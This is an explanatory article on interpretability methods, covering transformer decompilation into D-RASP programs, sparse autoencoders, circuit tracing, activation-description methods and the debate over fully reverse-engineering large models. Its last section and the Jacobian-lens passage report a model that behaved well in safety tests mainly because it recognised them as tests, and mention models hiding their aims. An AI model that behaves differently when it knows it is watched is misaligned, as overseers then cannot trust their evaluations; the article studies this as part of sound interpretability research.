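The program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer can use every variable from the layers before it. With four heads, a layer keeps the existing variables and adds four new ones for each. Giving each of these its own per-position function then doubles the total, so there are ten times as many variables after every layer. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The line-counting code in the paper's appendix gives these figures for a network with four layers of four heads:

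| Layer | Variables going in | `select` lines | Variables coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

The other operations bring the total to 16,201,616 lines. A network with one layer of four heads needs only 56 lines. The length of the lists of numbers doesn't affect the line count. Earlier translations of transformers into logic needed a formula for every number in the list, and those numbers usually have no meaning individually.

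### Cutting the program to three lines

A program of 16 million lines may be perfectly faithful to the network, but it is too long to read. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues shorten it by removing connections that the network doesn't need. To test a connection, they replace what it carries with a constant and check whether the network's answers change.

Testing the connections one at a time would take too long. The researchers instead put an adjustable gate on every connection and train all the gates together to minimise

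D(original, pruned) + λ · (number of connections kept)

D measures how far the pruned network's predicted probabilities are from the original's, and λ sets how much weight to give a shorter program. The method first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then expands only the remaining ones into separate paths and pairs, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrink to three lines. In the 13-line example above, only the lines that define `a1`, `logits3` and `prediction` would remain. All four `select` lines are unnecessary because a letter counts the same wherever it appears.

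The method then replaces the remaining matrices and functions, where possible, with known ones from a library. The library includes `k==q`, `k==q-1` for the previous position, and a function that turns the largest number in a list into 1 and the others into 0. Readers can understand a replaced step from the code alone. If no replacement works, the program keeps the learned matrix or function, and the reader gets a picture of the matrix or some sample inputs and outputs.

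In the published programs, the library accounts for only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the per-position functions. The program for sorting numbers begins with this line:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
```

The name `(a)` is as uninformative as `sub_401000` in a decompiled binary. It refers to a matrix of over 22,000 numbers. The matrix has a simple pattern, in which numbers slightly larger than the current one score highest. If the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 4, the highest score goes to 9. A per-position function then makes the choice definite. The program has only five lines, but a reader has to study the picture of the matrix to learn how it sorts.

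### A copying program and a bracket counter

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Leaving out some special treatment of the markers, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
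prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)
```

The first two lines record, for each position, the token just before it. The next two find the position whose previous token matches the current one and fetch the token there. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14. In the original list, 23 follows 14, so the program writes 23. Once the whole list is copied, the sixth line makes the program write the end marker, `EOS`.

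Researchers already knew this mechanism as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues described it in 2022 in language models, where it continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Finding one used to take a person who knew what to look for, but here the method produced it automatically. The result also works for lists of any length, whereas a circuit usually applies only to inputs of one length or pattern because it connects particular positions.

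The program also lets a reader predict what it would do on inputs outside the task, such as lists with repeats. If the list were 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions would have 14 before them, so `a2` would be an even mixture of 23 and 9, which doesn't determine the number to write next. The network may or may not do the same, since the researchers compared it with the program only on lists without repeats.

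Another network learned about nested brackets, with `a` for an opening bracket, `b` for a closing one and at most four open at once. It has to say which tokens may come next. `aggregate` returns shares, not counts, so the network cannot directly check whether four brackets are open. It gets round this with the start marker, which occurs exactly once and therefore serves as a unit. After `aaaa`, the share of `a` is 4/5 and that of the start marker is 1/5. Another `a` is allowed only if

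share of a − share of b < 4 × share of the start marker

Both sides are 4/5 here, so the network rules out a fifth `a`. This rule does not appear in the program, whose second line is just `new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)`. The researchers worked it out from sample inputs and outputs of that function. The rule describes what the function does, much like a comment an analyst adds to decompiled code.

### Which networks the method could decompile

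Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as `10` repeated any number of times. For each, they trained networks with many settings and kept the network that did best on longer inputs.

| | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
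| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with many repeats, and checking whether the number of 1s is even. Some of the successes were on easy tasks. Three of the nine formal-language programs don't use attention, because the allowed next tokens either depend only on the current token or are always the same.

In the five networks that generalized but that the method failed to decompile, layer normalization had an effect that a fixed multiplier could not reproduce. One of these networks was trained on a language that a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express, so the failure is consistent with theory. Another was trained on the bracket language with a maximum depth of three. It was 100% accurate at every length tested, and the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so the failure seems to come from what that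 particular network happened to learn rather than from the difficulty of the task.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think the method fails on networks that did not generalize because those networks rely on a tangle of rules of thumb, so there is no short program to find. They therefore regard the failure as a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method. The test may also contribute, because a program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including its erratic answers to inputs that are too long for it. The researchers therefore took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer inputs, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. The method then worked for three of them, but the other three remained unreadable even on inputs they handled well.

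The link between generalizing and yielding a program is also less strict than the table suggests. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten more networks that differed only in their random starting values. At least three networks that did not generalize still yielded programs, and no program could be extracted from three that did.

### What 90% agreement leaves open

A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of randomly generated inputs, a threshold the researchers say they chose by common sense. The threshold is stricter for tasks with long answers, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer a mismatch. If errors were independent, matching 90% of 50-token answers would require matching about 99.8% of the tokens. In the task of finding the most frequent letter, where the answer is a single token, matching 90%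 of the tokens would be enough.

The percentage does not show whether the mismatches have something in common. A D-RASP program could match the network on 95% of inputs and fail on every input of one rare kind, much as the faulty `decode6` went wrong only in the last band of the grid. A single mismatch would be enough to reject the program by the standard of Decompile-Diverge.

The researchers also apply the threshold before the final simplification. Replacing learned operations with library ones makes a program easier to read, but can make it less faithful. On average, the replacement did not reduce faithfulness, and the published programs match their networks on about 95% of inputs. But the match rate fell from 94% to 86% for one program that counts from one number to another, and from 92% to 80% for one that finds the more common digit in each of three interleaved strings.

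A program may also do the task well without matching the network closely. The published program for the copying task scores 100% on the task but matches the network only 94% of the time. The network is right at least 99% of the time at every length, so on the same inputs the two should agree at least 99% of the time. Either the researchers measured the two published figures on different inputs or one of them is a mistake.

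### More than one program can fit

Different settings of λ can produce different programs for the same network. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that passed the 90% threshold gave the same program. For another seven, the runs differed only in how much they removed, so one program's parts were a subset of another's. For the remaining four, at least one run kept a different selection of parts. The website for *Decompiling Transformers* lets readers switch between these versions and see what each one computes.

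Networks trained on the same task can also learn different programs. This table shows what the method recovered from the ten networks with different starting values.

| Task | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated number | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 9 | 4 |

Even within one network, the program can change during training. One network that copies lists in which no pair of neighbouring numbers occurs twice was over 99% accurate at every length after 3,300 training steps. Its program then compared the current and previous tokens separately and added the scores. After more training, its accuracy was no higher, but the program combined three tokens into a single variable in a per-position layer and compared those combinations.

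Comparing outputs would not distinguish these two programs, since both copy correctly. It also would not distinguish Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting programs, whose transformers were all at least 96% accurate. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues have better evidence than matching outputs, because each line in a D-RASP program comes from a path in the network whose removal would change the network's answers.

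But the program may still work differently from the network. The method trains new constants for the connections it removes and refits some of the per-position functions to bring the program's outputs closer to the network's. These adjustments could make up for the removal of a path that the network uses. This hardly matters for predicting the network's answers on similar inputs, but it matters more for predicting what else will be affected by changing one part of the network.

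### MIPS and recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, an earlier method that turns recurrent neural networks, rather than transformers, into Python code. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a fixed list of numbers, its state, after each item.

MIPS looks for a way to represent the state as whole numbers. The network then becomes a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. Suppose a recurrent network has learned to check whether the number of 1s so far is even. Its state needs only two values, and the table would be:

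| Current state | Next input | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula for parity is `state = state ^ bit`, where `^` gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. None of the transformers in the D-RASP experiments learned to compute parity on longer inputs. A transformer has no state that it updates from one token to the next, so it can't use this formula in the same form.

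MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. Michaud and colleagues point out that MIPS learns nothing from human code, so it does not depend on whether anyone has already published a similar algorithm. The comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. MIPS also had a different goal from D-RASP. Michaud and colleagues measured whether the code solved the task, which a program can do without following the network's own method.

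Other researchers change the network so that a program is easier to extract. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, starts from a "Discrete Transformer" built for this purpose.

### Python programs for attention heads

Nobody has turned a whole language model into a program of this kind. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes a more limited attempt on larger models, using programs to predict which tokens each attention head attends to. The models were GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

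The researchers recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest connections. The model wrote Python functions to reproduce the pattern from the text alone, and could then revise the best function once after seeing its errors. Producing the 1,664 final programs, one for each head, cost about $150.

The score for a program is the overlap between its attention weights and the real ones:

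IoU = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first word and 20% to the previous word, and a program predicts 100% for the first word. The overlap is 0.8 / (1.0 + 0.2), or 67%. The program scores fairly high even though it misses the previous word.

This matters because many heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token. With the best available program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. However, for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Such a program may predict a head's attention well, but it is weaker evidence that Claude understood that head.

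Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type increased it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads.

The heads that are easiest to describe are often ones the model hardly needs, so a harder test is to compare the programs with simply removing the heads. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs did no better than removing them until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or removed. On question-answering tests, the two methods gave almost the same results until researchers had replaced about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

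Even a perfect set of such programs would leave most of the model unexplained, because they reproduce which tokens a head takes information from, but not what information it takes or what the per-position layers do with it. D-RASP programs cover all of these steps, but for much smaller networks.

Researchers might not need to decompile a large model if they can show that it works like a small one they already understand. Sun and Toneva compared models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights seemed to solve the task the same way as one with 160 million. An explanation of the small model might therefore also apply to the large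 one, at least for this task.

D-RASP's developers do not expect to decompile a whole language model into a short program. They argue that the model's training data is too varied, because it includes grammar and facts about the world as well as anything resembling an algorithm. In their conference slides, they suggest that language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and they see induction heads as a sign of this.

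Extracting those programs would require changing the method, which currently works only with GPT-2's way of representing positions. Most newer models represent positions differently. By the same line count, a full translation of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out every line, but the result can be readable only if the model needs very few of those lines for the task.

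## Labelling the parts of a large language model

A decompiler can usually work out where the variables are in a stripped binary before anyone tries to guess their names, but nobody knows at the start what the variables in a large language model are. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Careful labelling can't make up for a bad split, because a part that does two unrelated things has no good short name.

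D-RASP gets its parts by following every path through a small network. A large model has far too many paths for that, so most researchers look for features in its activations, label them, and trace how they affect one another, one input at a time.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, put it, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features:

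| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 |
| Legal text | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Activations of 3 and 4 could then mean "Texas" at strength 3 together with "dogs" at strength 4. They could also mean "legal text" at strength 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The ambiguity does little harm if texts rarely mention both Texas and dogs. C programmers sometimes save space in a similar way, by letting two variables share memory when the program never needs both at once.

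A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from those features as x̂. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a charge for every active feature, and λ sets the price. With λ = 0.1, the loss for activations of 3 and 4 would be:

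| Active features | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Texas 3, dogs 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Legal text 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal text 4.95 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The loss is lowest with "legal text" alone, at slightly less than its full strength. The autoencoder's answer is probably right for most inputs, but it is wrong if the sentence was about a dog in Texas. Training also has to find the features, which are given in this example.

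The resulting features can be narrower than a reader would like. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, so none of the extracted features was a general "say 'during'" feature. Features in larger sets were even more specialised. A specialised feature can also take over cases from a general one, which may then represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

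### Writing a label and scoring it

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes using GPT-4 to label every neuron in a version of GPT-2. The researchers worked with neurons because they had no better units for the whole model. The procedure has three steps, which later pipelines still use.

1. Collect pieces of text on which the neuron is active, with its activation for each token, and ask a language model for a short description.
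2. Give a language model only the description and some other text, and ask it to predict the activations.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For a neuron that responds to dogs, two possible labels might give these predictions:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "animals" |
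|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| puppy | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "dogs" scores 0.997 and "animals" scores 0.41. If the test text had "river" and "Tuesday" in place of "cat" and "horse", both labels would score 0.997. The score can separate two labels only if the test text includes words that fit one label but not the other, much as the ten tests for `decode6` checked only the parts of the grid they reached.

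This version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had a description scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when it generated counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses, which is a way of adding near misses.

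Newer pipelines label features instead of neurons and provide more evidence. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues show the text that activates it most strongly, text that activates it at various weaker levels, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. On two automatic measures of interpretability, their features scored much better than neurons, and larger sets of features scored better than smaller ones.

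The labels remain a weak point. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from an automatic label but generally found human labels more reliable. Their largest set for Haiku has 30 million features, so people can realistically label only the few that matter for the prompt being studied.

### Labels that describe the wrong thing

Bills and colleagues noticed early on that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. A description can also be wrong because two things appear together in the examples. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A labeller who saw a fish in every one of a feature's top images would probably write "fish", even if the feature responded to fingers.

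Other labels fit only a feature's strongest activations. Weak activations often have several unrelated causes, which a label based on the top examples does not describe. A label can also fit a weaker activation but not the strongest ones. In a graph for a sentence about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included one feature in a group for him and other celebrities, although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is useful for that sentence but would mislead anyone who applied it to a business report.

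A label can also correctly describe the input that activates a feature but leave out the feature's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. A neuron with either effect would get the same label and the same score.

Addition is a good test of labels because researchers can try every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had first looked at ordinary text examples and thought the feature represented any sum ending in 5, since every example they saw would have had such a sum. A reader who trusted that label would wrongly expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8. The researchers suspect that they make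 worse mistakes with features for vaguer things, such as dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

An experimenter can test a feature's label by changing the feature while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. This is like overwriting a variable in a debugger. If a variable called `lives` really holds the player's lives, setting it to 0 should end the game.

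*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two tests to the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all inputs that mention the concept in its label, and only on those. The second checked whether the neuron's representation of that concept affected the model's behaviour. Even for the labels GPT-4 was most confident in, error rates were high on the first test and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

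The labels on the addition features led to better predictions. To calculate 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, then combines them into 95. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, setting them to the negative of their usual strength, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The path for the approximate size still gave a number in the nineties, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The labels could be used to predict which digit would change, but not always its new value.

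They also measured how well the connections between features predict such effects in general. For pairs of features, they compared the calculated strength of the connection with how much the second feature changed when they switched off the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of labelled features is like a list of variables without the code that uses them. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, connects the features to explain how the model produced one particular token.

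A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, so it doesn't show what a layer does to them. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a transcoder, which receives the input to a per-position layer and learns to predict the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Its loss has the same two parts as an autoencoder's, with a slightly different penalty for active features. In their version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers as well as its own, which avoids long chains of nearly identical features.

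The method then draws a graph of the features that are active on the prompt. The strength of a connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w is a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 2. Adding up all the contributions to a feature gives its total input exactly. This works only because the method keeps the attention patterns, and the divisor in layer normalization, at the values they have on this prompt. D-RASP also used a fixed multiplier for layer normalization, but that one had to suit every input.

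Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An automatic step removes those with little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, and the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then label what remains and group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their examples, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out first that the state is Texas. A much simplified version of the graph is:

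```
Dallas  -> Texas ---------+
                          +-> say Austin -> "Austin"
capital -> say a capital -+
```

The full graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. The researchers tested the longer route in the original model after settling on the labels and groups.

| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
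| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The California features came from a prompt about Oakland, while the test prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, swapping the state features should not have made it name California's capital. When the researchers substituted places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to make the new features considerably stronger to change the answer.

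The changes in other features are weaker evidence than the changes in the model's answer. The researchers hold the model's activations fixed up to a certain layer during such a test, so any effect before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mostly on the model's output.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they chose the published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples, their account covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

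The features don't capture part of the rest at all. The transcoder for Haiku reproduced the layers' output with a normalised error of 21.7%, using an average of 235 active features per token. For a small research model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. When the researchers replaced all the per-position layers in the small model with the transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original's for half of the prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with very high confidence.

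Each graph still gives exactly the same output as the model, but only because the method adds the missing amounts back as "error nodes", so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Nobody can label error nodes, and they have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one failed example, a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

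Keeping the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, not that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". D-RASP automatically found this mechanism, called an induction head, in a much smaller network. With multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows that the model copied the letter B from the right answer, but not how it identified that answer.

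The transcoder may also produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in much the same direction (a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1), with a normalised error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer, so a graph's predictions are more reliable for nearby features than for distant ones.

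Other researchers can now look for such failures themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws these graphs for popular models with published weights.

### Splitting the weights

All these methods describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed for any one input.

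A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, which might split like this:

```
[ 2  1 ]   [ 1.5  1.5 ]   [  0.5  -0.5 ]
[ 1  2 ] = [ 1.5  1.5 ] + [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (1, −1). The first piece responds to what the two numbers in an input have in common and the second to how they differ, neither of which is obvious from the four original numbers.

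Researchers check such a split by removing the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need and seeing whether the output stays the same. They first split small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, so they could also compare the pieces with those mechanisms. The pieces add up to the real weights, so no part of the weights is left over, whereas a transcoder always leaves some error. But the pieces come without names, so someone still has to work out what each one is for, and can mislabel it in the same ways as a feature.

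### Reading activations as a list of words

Another approach skips the search for features and translates activations directly into words. The simplest translation is a list of tokens that the activations make the model more likely to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a way to make such lists, called the Jacobian lens.

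They change the activations h at layer ℓ very slightly and measure how this changes the activations in the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

The average is a table of numbers that converts activations from layer ℓ into the form the final layer uses. The model's own output step then turns the converted activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging matters because a table computed from a single prompt would mix up what an activation generally leads the model to output with how the model uses it in that context.

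When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. While it counted, the highest-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model read code containing a bug, the highest-scoring words showed that it had detected the bug before it wrote anything.

To test whether the model uses the words on the list, the researchers swap the strengths of two words in the activations, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the output changes to match. When they suppressed this whole class of activations, according to Anthropic, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. This suggests that the words matter for multi-step reasoning in particular. The lens therefore reveals little about most of what the model does, including grammar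 and simple recall.

The lens covers only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it. Its word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they only show the next word. The lists also don't show how the words relate to each other. If "fake" is among the top words during a safety test, the model may have recognised the test as artificial, or it may be processing a document about forgeries. To support the first reading, Gurnee and colleagues removed such words in some tests, and the model sometimes behaved worse afterwards.

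### Descriptions in whole sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to describe activations in full sentences. The first receives the activations for a token and writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The second receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. The method uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with English in place of the list of features.

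The models are scored by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always predicting the average activations and 1 if it reconstructs the original activations perfectly. They score about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text that Claude has written, and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

These descriptions have led to at least one discovery that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

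The researchers also tried editing a description. Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits, habits and carrots. They changed these to mice, houses and cheese, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended as intended, for example with "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines made little sense.

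But many of the details in the descriptions are false. If a text mentions a dynasty, its description may name a king who isn't in the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about other details. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for general themes, and trust claims more when they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

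*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether rebuilding activations accurately requires true descriptions. The researchers trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model. One was trained on honest summaries by Claude, as usual, and the other on summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the autoencoders' claims were true of the text.

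| | Honest start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that were true after practice | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that were true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although almost everything the second one wrote was false. Training to rebuild the activations made the first one's descriptions less truthful, but it did remove useless additions. When the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions early in training.

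One likely reason for the high scores is that descriptions usually end by quoting the last token of the text, and Claude quoted it correctly even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each summary still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may also contain clues that the second model learned to decode, such as a false statement about exercise books for a text about exercise. The result comes from one small model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces much more truthful descriptions, but it explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than the one trained on lies.

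## The dispute over reading a whole large model

Reading a whole large model the way a programmer reads source code would take far more than explaining how it responds to one prompt at a time. In 2025, researchers publicly disagreed about whether to keep trying, and experiments since then have given each side some support.

### Full reverse engineering, or enough for the job

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends trying to understand fully how networks work, though he grants that this might not be possible. One of his reasons is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, for example when a model may be hiding its aims. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer for a long time, whereas a proper debugger immediately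 shows how many assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice that a change will break it.

The goal of reading a whole large model only makes sense if networks contain something a person could read. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The network that adds by moving around a circle and the transformers that yielded D-RASP programs fit this hypothesis, but all of them are tiny.

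Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share Gao's goal. A few days before Gao's article appeared, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned to narrower problems. It now regards full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, from which researchers can learn the main factors behind a network's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have had some success with the legible structure but have made little progress on the rest.

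The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represents this recognition. When they subtracted the direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without understanding most of the model. Google DeepMind's researchers think it possible but unlikely that the direction also carries concepts related to bad behaviour, and that subtracting it caused the rise for that reason.

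Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that research shouldn't start at the level of neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't trace every molecule. They say it is only an assumption that networks reason in steps a person could grasp, and point out that a driver often can't explain why she chose one parking space over the next. They would rather find and adjust patterns that extend over many neurons, such as one for honesty.

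The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is an adjustment of that kind, so the two camps are closer in practice than their articles suggest. They disagree more about funding. Nanda's team wants some researchers to keep attempting full reverse engineering, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott advise planning as if it will fail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That claim is harder to defend now that researchers have used descriptions of Claude's activations to help explain its answers in Russian. But they relied mainly on the descriptions' general themes, so the result supports Nanda's case for partial understanding more than Gao's.

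Gao also disagrees with Nanda's team about how to measure progress. The team would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, as it would any other method. Gao wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation matches the network, and admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

### How long a full description would be

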